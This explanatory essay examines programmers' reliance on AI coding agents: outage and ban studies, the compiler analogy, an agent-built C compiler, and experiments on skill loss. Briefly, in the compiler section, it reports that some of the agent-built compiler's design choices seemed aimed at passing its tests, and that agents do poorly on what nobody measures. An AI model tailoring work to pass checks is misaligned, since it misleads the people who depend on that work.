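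Italian developers' output, counted as new projects, saved code changes and pull requests, fell by 6.4% during the ban, and their use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the first four working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and found no overall effect on output. Users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but less experienced users produced more, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of the time gave novices faulty code without their recognizing it, or that it distracted them. Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer period and found instead that novices gained the most output from access. An earlier version of the four-day study, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital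 Technology*, had reported that software releases fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. However, releases are rare, and the later version replaced that result.

The four-week figure is probably the better one, because software takes more than four days to design, write and test. But 6.4% is an average over everyone active on GitHub in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If one in four had been using it, the loss among them would be about 26%. The ban also left GitHub's Copilot available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found signs that Italians quickly began using tools to get around the ban. Most importantly, ChatGPT was only four months old. Hardly anyone had had time to forget how to program, so the drop in output reflects the loss of ChatGPT's help and almost no loss of ability. The ban also came before coding agents, so the same ban today would very likely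 reduce output far more.

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users of language models in South Korea went without them for four working days and kept diaries. They put off some tasks and dropped others, and they often underestimated how long the work would take without AI. They seem to have underestimated how much AI helped them, whereas the developers in METR's first trial overestimated it.

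Only one of the ten was a professional developer, a junior who described himself as unable to "even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week. All ten thought language models had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues nevertheless interpret the disruption as a sign that people had arranged their work around a tool they expected to have, rather than as a loss of skill. A four-day study without a comparison group cannot show which interpretation is right, and both may be true of the same person.

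Outages of coding agents are more recent, but most are too short to measure much. *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes one developer who turned to other tasks when Claude went down because he thought coding by hand might be slower. If people can save their coding for the afternoon, they lose little work in a morning outage, and it does not show what they could do without AI.

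### Electricity and search engines

Some of the Korean participants compared being without AI to being without a car, a dishwasher or Google. Their comparison suggests an objection to the concern about over-reliance. People depend on many technologies and are better off for it, so the size of a dependence does not by itself make it dangerous. A software team without electricity produces nothing, so by the definition above its dependence on electricity is 100%, higher than in any row of the table. Programmers depend just as completely on compilers.

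The objection is right about that, but AI only partly shares the features that make electricity safe to depend on. One is that users can prepare for its loss. A hospital keeps a generator, and any generator will do, because the current is the same whoever supplies it. A team that uses Claude Code can likewise keep an account with OpenAI or a model that runs on its own machines. The replacement may be weaker, and the team will have to adapt its instructions and habits, but having one would make a loss of 100 units much smaller.

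Without a second supplier, the fallback may fail along with the main service. On 29 September 2026, errors hit Anthropic's chat service, its coding agent and the API that other companies' software uses within the same hour, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). A week earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Status* page had listed errors on three Claude models at once, so switching models might not have helped. Sometimes a fallback from the same supplier does keep working. On 11 March, the API kept working during nearly three hours of failed sign-ins to Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026).

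Another fallback is to ask a person. Some of the Korean participants had stopped doing so because they felt it burdened others, and one preferred to switch from ChatGPT to another model. When they had to ask people during the study, a few found the help better than what the AI gave them. Colleagues can only fill this role while they keep the skill themselves, which is less likely if everyone on the team uses the same AI.

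People also notice a power failure at once, whereas an AI service can keep running while giving bad answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that 14.5% of those in generative AI services involved invalid output from the model. People, not automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other services, and the AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control. These were faults in how the service ran, and an ordinary mistake by a model that is working normally does not trigger an incident.

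Loss of ability is even harder to notice. In the example, W could fall from 100 to 80 and then to 60 while the team kept making 180 units every year. A manager would learn of it only by having people occasionally work without AI, ideally on randomly chosen tasks as in METR's trials, and comparing the results with earlier ones. If the team in the example did this on one working day in 20, it would produce 5 fewer units a year, a drop of just under 3%.

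## Whether AI is another compiler

Few programmers worry that they depend completely on compilers. Programmers once wrote assembly language, in which each line stands for one processor instruction. Compilers took over that work, and later languages took over reserving and releasing memory. Most programmers now have neither skill and seem no worse off, so they may also stop needing to write code by hand.

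### The case for letting the skill go

Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, argues this from his own career. When he started, some programmers still wrote assembly, and others read the assembly that their new tools produced to see whether they liked it. Over time they stopped reading it. A few experts kept tuning assembly by hand, for example to get the most out of a games console, but very few newcomers learned it. Dash thinks that leaving this layer to the people who make compilers was easily worth the slight discomfort.

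He expects AI to do the same to code in general. A team would write a specification, give the agents enough context, pay for enough attempts that some can fail, and enforce tests, including human tests with a named, accountable person. Nobody would read the code, just as hardly anyone reads what a compiler produces. Dash accepts that programmers will grieve over this. Writing elegant Python may become like hand-tuning assembly, a skill with a small market. He hopes that, in return, they will think harder about what the software is for.

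Some engineers Anthropic interviewed in 2025 made the same comparison. One was glad to have learned linked lists, a way of arranging data in memory that newer languages handle automatically, but cared more about what the code makes possible. Another admitted to losing skills but said they could come back if needed. Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, recalls that programmers became far more ambitious once compilers were reliable, and that whole industries followed. Dix (2026), in *The end of programming*, goes furthest and expects both handwritten code and human code review to die out, with people checking only the end result.

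Their history is mostly right, though another Anthropic engineer pointed out that most programmers lost a deep understanding of memory as compilers took over. But programmers once needed assembly both to write programs and to check the compiler's work, and compilers became good enough that they no longer needed it for either. Agents can clearly write programs. Whether people can also stop checking the agents' work depends on how far agents share the properties that made it safe to stop checking compilers' output. A compiler's input has a defined meaning, the same input normally gives the same output, errors are rare and reproducible, and a community of specialists maintains the compiler.

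People who compare AI to a compiler rarely mean it literally. Klaiber (2026) argues in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them* that using a language model to translate programs directly into processor instructions would take enormous amounts of computing for work that ordinary algorithms do in milliseconds or seconds. He expects models to run compilers as tools and to write parts of them. An agent therefore adds a layer above the compiler, and the compiler will translate any mistake the agent makes.

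### What the input means

The C standard defines what a valid C program does. If a compiled program misbehaves, an expert can compare its source code with the standard and work out whether the programmer or the compiler is at fault. No such standard defines what an English request to an AI agent means. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of asking for error handling in a function, which could mean validating the input, returning an error code or writing to a log.

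A huge number of possible programs would fit a request for a note-taking app. The agent picks one, and so decides how secure the app is, how it handles odd cases and much else. The user may only find out later which choices it made. Keles considers these choices the main difference between agents and compilers, and thinks agents would still make them even if models stopped making mistakes.

In *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, Bleecher Snyder (2026) calls the comparison a category error. He thinks Claude is better than a compiler and stresses the value of working across layers, from product plans down to code. He also points out that compilers make choices too, and that most engineers have little idea how. But a compiler's choices mainly affect how fast an online shop's checkout runs, and should not affect what it charges. An agent told to stop customers from using a discount code twice may also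 decide whether someone with two different codes gets both discounts.

The line is less clear than this suggests, because the C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest number that a signed integer variable can hold. A programmer might guard against this overflow by checking whether x + 1 is less than x. The compiler may assume that the overflow never happens, which means the check can never succeed, and delete the check. The standard permits this, whatever the programmer meant. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that programmers who use a library usually rely on a short description of it and many unwritten assumptions.

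So even ordinary programming involves some guesswork about meaning. Nobody can list all the gaps in an English request, but the C standard lists many of the gaps in C, and programmers have tools that look for them, which makes them easier to manage.

### Different code from the same request

Trail of Bits also notes that running the same prompt twice will probably produce different code. Turning off the model's randomness does not fully solve this, because the results change when the model's provider updates it.

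In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar replies that engineers have always built reliable systems from unpredictable parts. For example, many runtimes reclaim memory at moments the programmer cannot predict, and the program still gives the right answer. He recommends treating agents the same way, with clear specifications, tests and feedback.

Haldar is mostly right. Also, a team normally runs the agent once and keeps the code, so the code stays the same even if the agent would write something different tomorrow.

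Variation matters more if the team keeps only the specification and regenerates the code, as Monperrus suggests. Suppose the shop's specification leaves 20 small choices open, and each new version has a 95% chance of making any given choice the same way as before. If the choices are independent, the chance that all 20 stay the same is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Nearly two in three regenerations would therefore change something customers may rely on, even though every version met the specification.

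### How often they are wrong and who fixes them

Compilers also make mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, which generates random C programs to test compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code from valid input. Such an error can go unnoticed until the compiled software fails in use (*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, 2019).

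But it took a purpose-built tool to find many of these bugs, while agents' errors turn up in ordinary tasks. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), five models wrote programs that control industrial machines. Of 1,505 direct attempts, 157 (about 10%) produced a program that compiled but behaved wrongly. Some of the models were already old, and the best agents probably do better now. Still, few programmers would accept a compiler that got one ordinary program in ten wrong.

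Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, thinks what happens after someone reports a bug matters more than the bug itself. A compiler's maintainers can find the faulty lines, repair them and add a test that will fail if the fault returns. Researchers can't yet reliably trace a language model's mistake to particular parameters among its billions and correct them. A team can repair the code that an agent wrote, but the model may make the same mistake for the next team.

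Compilers also benefit from having many users. GCC and Clang, the two best-known free C compilers, compile huge numbers of programs, so one person's bug report helps everyone else. But the code an agent writes for one business may run nowhere else. Valim (2026), in *Evolving programming languages in the AI era*, wonders whether people will still collaborate on shared libraries if an agent can build exactly what each of them needs. If they stop, fewer people will run each piece of code and notice its faults.

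A few compilers come with a mathematical proof that their translation is correct. Eline notes that Csmith found many bugs in the optimisers of C compilers, the parts that make programs faster, but none in CompCert's verified optimiser. Yet very few people use verified compilers. Programmers stopped reading assembly without waiting for such a proof, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from agents. Not every user has to understand the tool either, as long as somebody does and can repair it.

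### Programming in English

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1979) attacked the idea of instructing computers in ordinary language. He thought people were wrong to see formal notation as a burden, because its simple rules exclude a great deal of the nonsense that is easy to write, and hard to notice, in English. He also doubted that giving the machine more of the work would leave people with less, since it also takes work to avoid misunderstandings between them. By his account, mathematics stalled while it relied on words and advanced quickly once it had good symbols.

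Gabriella Gonzalez makes a modern version of the argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, a program that coordinates coding agents, and invited people to have an agent build it. Gonzalez found that the specification was full of database fields, formulas and outright code. She asked Claude Code to build the program in Haskell. The result had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

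classy.dk's *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes a library that its author published without any code, as 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests. Claude turned it into 250 lines of Python.

Specifications can still save work. Symphony's was one sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, so reading it instead of the code saves most of the reading. Monperrus got a working agent from a 926-word specification. How short a specification can be depends largely on how many details its writer will leave to the coding agent. Someone building a small agent may not care how it words its error messages, but a shop owner cares a lot about how the shop's software calculates prices.

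Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts in *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* that English is ambiguous, but argues that almost all programs already begin as requests in ordinary language. Programmers deal with the ambiguity by asking questions, such as whether a customer who wants a daily average means the mean or the median. An agent can now join that conversation, and each round of asking, testing and revising makes the specification more exact. Brooker thinks critics imagine going from a vague request to a perfect program in one step, and so mistake the extra rounds for failures. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, similarly thinks Dijkstra was right about compilers and operating systems, but that people often discover what a business application should do only by building and trying it.

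This reply works for any gap that somebody notices. If the agent asks whether two discount codes can be combined, the shop's owner can answer without reading code. But Brooker concedes that the need for another round of conversation may not be obvious, and where exact answers matter he would sometimes go back to formal notation. Suppose the agent rounds every discount down to the nearest dollar, and neither it nor the owner thinks to mention rounding. Tests based on their conversation may all use round numbers and pass.

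### The C compiler that Claude built

Writing a C compiler should suit agents unusually well because the language has a standard, large test suites exist, and agents can check their results against other compilers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, describes one attempt.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler in Rust without internet access. Each ran in a loop and picked a new task whenever it finished one. To avoid duplicating work, it claimed each task by writing a small file that the others could read. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, as well as several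 large databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for high-quality test suites that people had already written, including GCC's, and added checks as he saw what Claude got wrong. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they got stuck because all 16 kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes.

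He solved this by using GCC, a compiler known to work. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug was probably in how Claude's compiler had handled its files, and the script could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC too. This let different agents work on different bugs. Few software projects have a finished equivalent that agents can check their work against.

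The finished compiler still relied on GCC for some jobs. Ordinary PCs start up in an old 16-bit mode, and Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for it, over Linux's limit of 32, so it called GCC instead. The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, were buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with all optimisations on, the compiled programs were less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

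Lattner, who built Clang, called the result real progress and compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He found nothing new in the design, which followed GCC and LLVM, the system on which Clang is based. Several choices seemed aimed at passing tests, so he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its test suite. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a compiler specialist, reports that the compiler accepted many programs it should have rejected. Its source contained a standard optimisation, so someone who only read the source might well have thought the optimisation worked, but the compiler did not perform it in any of a few trials.

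Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith, tested Lattner's worry. Others had found that Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith. Regehr tested the compiler with YARPGen, another random program generator, then cut each failing program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the cause. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests found no more mistranslations, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. The compiler was evidently not hopelessly tailored to its original tests.

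But clean runs do not prove that the compiler is correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a random tester eventually stops finding bugs because its own biases keep it from reaching the rest. Regehr also describes the 11 faults as basic mistakes that a serious compiler would not have. When one test program contained undefined behaviour, Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler to suit it. Regehr easily noticed and discarded the change, but someone who knew less about C might have kept it. He did not try to judge whether the other fixes were good in any deeper sense, writing, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler."

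Agents have since become better at this. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes tests of Axon, a compiler for a small language. An agent wrote Axon under human supervision, along with proofs that its core translates correctly. The proofs did not cover the part that prints the final instructions, and they relied on a description of the processor that might be wrong. In the first round of tests on those two parts, 82% of 8,200 random programs exposed a fault. Agents traced the failures to five faults and repaired them for about $19, and the next 4,600 programs ran correctly.

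### When the comparison holds

Regehr thinks Claude's compiler would not have had its translation faults if Carlini had tested it with Csmith and YARPGen from the start. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, he argues that agents can't be trusted to do well on anything that nobody measures. He suspects the compiler produced slow programs because no test measured their speed.

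Regehr also describes a case in which an agent did better than the experts. Compilers contain small functions that derive facts about a number, for example that it is always even. A function that derives no facts is safe but useless, while one that derives false facts leads to wrong programs. He gave Codex one tool that checked whether its functions were safe and another that measured how much they could derive, so a trivial function could not satisfy both. Codex's functions were better than any he had seen in LLVM or in his own group's earlier work.

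Programmers can treat an agent much like a compiler when someone has stated exactly what the code must do, a strong check that the agent did not write covers a vast range of inputs, and someone can trace a failure and keep it fixed. The Bun rewrite came fairly close to meeting these conditions, because the old program and its tests supplied the right answers. Similarly, if the shop wanted an agent to replace its tax calculation with a faster one, it could run both versions on a million past orders and compare every result. It could not do that for a new loyalty scheme, because there are no past results to compare.

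Some qualities of code are hard to check automatically even with a precise specification. Regehr's examples include security, needless complexity and whether the code will be easy to change later. In March 2026 he thought code written by agents was generally unsuitable where these qualities matter. Lattner is more enthusiastic about AI, but he expects engineers at his company to understand AI-assisted work as deeply as work they wrote by hand. Dash's team never looks at its code, so it would not meet that standard.

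Dash is right that only a small share of programmers still work on the lower layers, and that this has been enough. The specialists who maintain GCC and Clang can serve everyone who writes C, because everyone uses the same few compilers. But agents write different code for every team, and no small group of experts could maintain all of it. Where the automatic checks are weak, each team still needs someone who can read its code and tell when it is wrong.

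## What AI assistance does to programming skill

A team that needs someone to judge its code needs new programmers to learn how and experienced ones to keep the ability. AI could interfere with skill formation (gaining a new ability) or cause skill decay (losing an ability through lack of practice). Researchers can detect poor skill formation in an afternoon by having two groups learn the same thing, one with AI and one without, and then testing both. To detect decay, they would have to test the same people twice, months or years apart.

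Programming also involves several skills. Suppose the online shop charges a customer $81 instead of $90. Debugging means finding which of the shop's hundreds of files causes the error. Reading code means following what the lines in that file do, and writing code means producing the corrected line. Design involves larger choices, such as whether to store discounts with each order or with each customer. Agents now do much of the writing. A person who supervises them mainly needs to read, debug and design, so losing the ability to write code does little harm unless the other skills depend on it.

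### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation erodes skill, describes industrial plants where computers have taken over most of the control and people supervise them. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest, and lose the easier work that gave them practice.

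When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level by hand, a few adjustments bring the output there smoothly, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. An operator who used to be good at this but has spent years watching a computer do it may perform like a beginner again. Yet operators usually have to take over from the computer because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

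Bainbridge also applied the argument to knowledge. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens. The first people to watch over automated plants had learned by running them manually. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Her argument therefore covers both the first operators losing their skills and later operators not developing them well.

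A plant operator may have only seconds to respond to a fault, whereas a programmer can often restore yesterday's version of the program and spend a day on the problem. But the programmer may get no alarm. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late, and an AI agent that keeps patching the symptoms of a bad design could do the same.

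### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic applied a similar idea to programming in its 2025 staff survey, which also included interviews with 53 engineers and researchers. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them if they rely on it too much. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

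Some of the engineers worried about losing skills. One was more afraid of losing the ability to supervise AI than of losing the ability to work without it. Another explained that debugging by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns less about the system. A third engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool, but now asked AI how to use it and could no longer answer teammates' questions from memory.

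Others were not worried about losing skills. "I don't worry too much about skill erosion," said one, who found that AI still required careful thought and sped up some kinds of learning. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will go back to how it was before AI.

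These are opinions, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to respond. The study is from August 2025, when more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Anthropic's staff have delegated much more since then, so they presumably get less practice now.

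A newer survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), suggests which kinds of practice people lose when they program with AI. Its 48 respondents, most of them software engineers, rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. They reported doing less of some activities with AI: breaking problems into parts, searching documentation, using a debugger (a tool for stepping through a program line by line) and discussing technical problems with colleagues. Writing and fixing code differed only slightly on average. The differences were larger among people with at least five years' experience.

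If the ratings are accurate, people are losing practice at the skills they need to supervise agents. But the ratings rely on memory, and some respondents may have had to think back a year or more to when they programmed without AI.

### Shen and Tamkin's experiment

The 52 programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial all used Python at least weekly, and 29 of them had been coding for seven years or more. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do other work while they wait for something, such as a reply from a database.

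Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. One was to write a timer that prints a message every second while other parts of the program run, and the other was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. All of them could read the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. Shen and Tamkin checked screen recordings for cheating because, in an early pilot, 35% of the people they told not to use AI used it anyway.

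The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. AI did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

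The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three instead of one, and had to fix them alone. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as forgetting to wait for a function to finish. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

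They also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users by how they used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
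| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| No AI | 26 | 67% | 23 |

The 12 people in the first three rows scored about 33% on average, and the 12 in the next three about 69%. The high scorers were no slower, averaging about 23 minutes to the others' 24. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores.

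These results don't show that people who use AI thoughtfully learn as much as those who don't use it. The participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask about concepts may be better at learning new libraries anyway. The no-AI group must have included such people too, and they probably scored well above that group's average of 67%. Comparing the better half of the AI users with everyone in the no-AI group therefore makes AI look better than it is. The subgroups of AI users are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

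The overall result also has limits. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points, going by the reported statistics. The participants learned one library in one session and took the quiz immediately afterwards. They were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the following week.

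GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave people with even less to do. That seems likely, although someone with a good agent may have less need to know Trio. Commercial bias is an unlikely explanation for the result, since the trial came out of a research programme at Anthropic, an AI vendor. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that two vendor-run studies of skill loss went against the vendors' interests.

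The no-AI group scored higher at every level of experience, so even people who have programmed for seven years seem to learn less when they use AI.

### What students remembered two days later

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) that tested whether the difference lasts beyond the session. It analysed the results of 55 students, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C. The students had 30 minutes for three short C exercises. One group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other could use Google with its AI features turned off.

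The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the Google group 69%. The students then answered ten questions about the work from memory, and the ChatGPT group scored lower, with 41% to the Google group's 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap had hardly changed, so the ChatGPT users had probably learned less to begin with rather than forgotten it faster.

This test measured memory more than skill. Some questions covered general programming concepts, but others covered details of the students' own solutions. The first question asked students to recall a line they had submitted. Immediately after the session, 85% of the Google group recalled it accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Students who can't recall a line may still be able to write a similar program a week later, but the experiment didn't test this.

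Time may explain part of the gap. The ChatGPT group averaged 16 minutes on the exercises and the Google group 24, and people tend to remember more of what they spend longer on. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this, because ChatGPT was the reason the students finished sooner. The ChatGPT group's average also combines students who worked in very different ways. About half pasted in the exercise and accepted the answer, while the rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it.

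### Whether experienced programmers lose skill

The evidence that AI erodes programming skills is much weaker than the headlines suggest. A June 2026 *Nature* report, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Is AI ruining our skills?*, has a subtitle about AI degrading software engineers' abilities, but the only experiment on software engineers it describes, Shen and Tamkin's, did not show that anyone had lost an ability.

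No published study appears to have tested experienced developers without AI, let them use it for months, and then tested them without it again. The closest is *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026), which surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, with 95 answering both times. Most felt they spent less time on nearly every kind of development task, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe also asked about skill but did not report those answers in this paper. The participants were already using AI when the survey began, so even a skill test at both points would have missed any earlier loss.

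A proper study would also be hard to run now. Developers like those who turned down METR's second trial might decline a skill test, and if they rely on AI most, the results would understate the decay in skill.

The remaining evidence is mostly individual accounts. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes taking a coding test after more than ten years of programming, some of it spent handing work to agents. The problem was simple and he could have taught someone the solution, but he could not write it and gave up. He says he kept his knowledge of design but lost the ability to turn it into code. It is unclear from the essay how quickly he could have regained that ability, and he did not test his debugging or code reading, which matter more for supervising an agent.

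Other professions offer slightly more evidence. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Their skills had clearly decayed, but this took years and the system was not AI.

Doctors' detection rates fell after they began using AI for colonoscopies. This looks like much faster decay, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the study. It covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds. Two related measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse. According to the same review, pilots mostly kept their manual skills while their cognitive skills declined. If programming is similar, people might keep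 their fluency with a language longer than their ability to work out why a program fails. But Malouf's experience was closer to the reverse, so the comparison may not apply to programming.

### Skills that return and skills nobody needs

Research on memory gives some support to the Anthropic engineer who expected lost skills to come back if needed. Relearning something usually takes less time than learning it did, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found in the 1880s. Malouf might have passed his coding test after a week of practice. If programming skills do come back this way, their decay would matter little to a team that permanently lost its AI, because its experienced members could recover within weeks or months.

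Practice helps less with the skill of supervising AI. A programmer who can no longer write a piece of code notices immediately, as Malouf did, and can start practising. Someone who has become worse at spotting errors sees fewer of them, just as they would if the AI were making fewer. A skill that would take a month to recover could therefore stay lost for years. Practice also can't bring back a skill that someone never had. One senior engineer at Anthropic, who had learned to program "the hard way", said that a junior would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving instead of blindly accepting the AI's output.

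Some skills may not be worth recovering. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI spreads, and they left code writing out of their quiz, partly because anyone can look up a syntax error. They consider debugging, reading code and understanding concepts more important for supervising AI.

It is uncertain whether people can do that. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students a quiz on web programming, then had them build a small game with either a coding agent or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of code. Among the agent users, weaker programmers produced code as accurate as stronger programmers did. But students who had done better on the quiz understood their finished code better, whichever tool they used.

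So knowledge of programming languages apparently still helps people understand what an agent writes. This is only a correlation, and the stronger students may have been better at answering questions about code. A better test would be to teach one group of beginners to write programs and another only to read and debug them, then compare how many of an agent's errors each group finds. If the second group found as many, writing code would look like one more skill that programmers can safely leave to a tool, as they did with writing assembly language.

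### Using AI without losing the learning

AI can also help people learn to program. Some of Anthropic's engineers said they learned faster with it and took on kinds of programming they would once have avoided. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) lists a 2023 trial in which an AI code generator helped learners aged 10 to 17 complete more work and did not harm their later coding by hand. But AI can be a poor tutor. One student in the UNSW experiment asked ChatGPT for hints instead of solutions, got circular and contradictory replies, and ran out of time on the second of the three exercises.

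Shen and Tamkin's high scorers asked for explanations, which suggests that asking helps, but they had chosen to ask. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* by requiring explanations from randomly chosen participants. The 78 participants knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a library for building websites. They had 90 minutes to build a program that lets students choose courses and warns them if two clash.

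One group of 26 worked without AI and another used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third used the same model, but had to explain in their own words how each substantial piece of AI-written code worked before they could add it to the program. A second AI model graded each explanation. If an explanation only described what the code did and not why it worked, the participant got a few guiding questions from the model and had to try again.

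Next, Sankaranarayanan took the AI away, put a bug into each program and gave everyone 30 minutes to fix it. The bug made the program show a course as added without saving it, so the course disappeared when the user reloaded the page.

| Group | Score for the program | Building time | Repaired the fault without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 minutes | 69% |
| Free use of AI | 92% | 48 minutes | 23% |
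| AI, with explanations required | 89% | 65 minutes | 62% |

People who had to explain the code were far more likely to repair it than people who used AI freely, and their programs were about as good. With 26 people in each group, the true difference in repair rates could be from about 14 to 63 percentage points, but even 14 points would be a useful improvement. Explaining made them take about a third longer than the unrestricted group, but they were still much faster than people working by hand.

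Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption may have helped independently of the explaining. Participants also took the test on their own programs immediately after building them, so it partly measured how well they knew that code rather than how well they could debug in general. It is unknown whether the benefit lasts for months or extends to experienced programmers.

Six of the free users managed the repair anyway. They had asked the AI for an average of about four explanations, compared with 0.4 among those who failed. Some free users sought explanations without being forced to, but most did not. Of those who had to give explanations, 72% at first found the requirement annoying, so a tool that lets people switch it off would probably lose much of the benefit.

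Making AI slightly harder to reach may also help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

For experienced programmers, the obvious remedy is regular practice. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She wanted the training to cover general ways of solving problems, because nobody can rehearse a fault they have not foreseen. Some of Anthropic's engineers practise by occasionally solving a problem themselves when they know Claude could do it. A team that worked without AI on one day in 20 would get practice and could measure how dependent it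 is on AI. Nobody seems to have tested how much practice is enough, or whether it should involve writing new code or finding faults in an agent's code.

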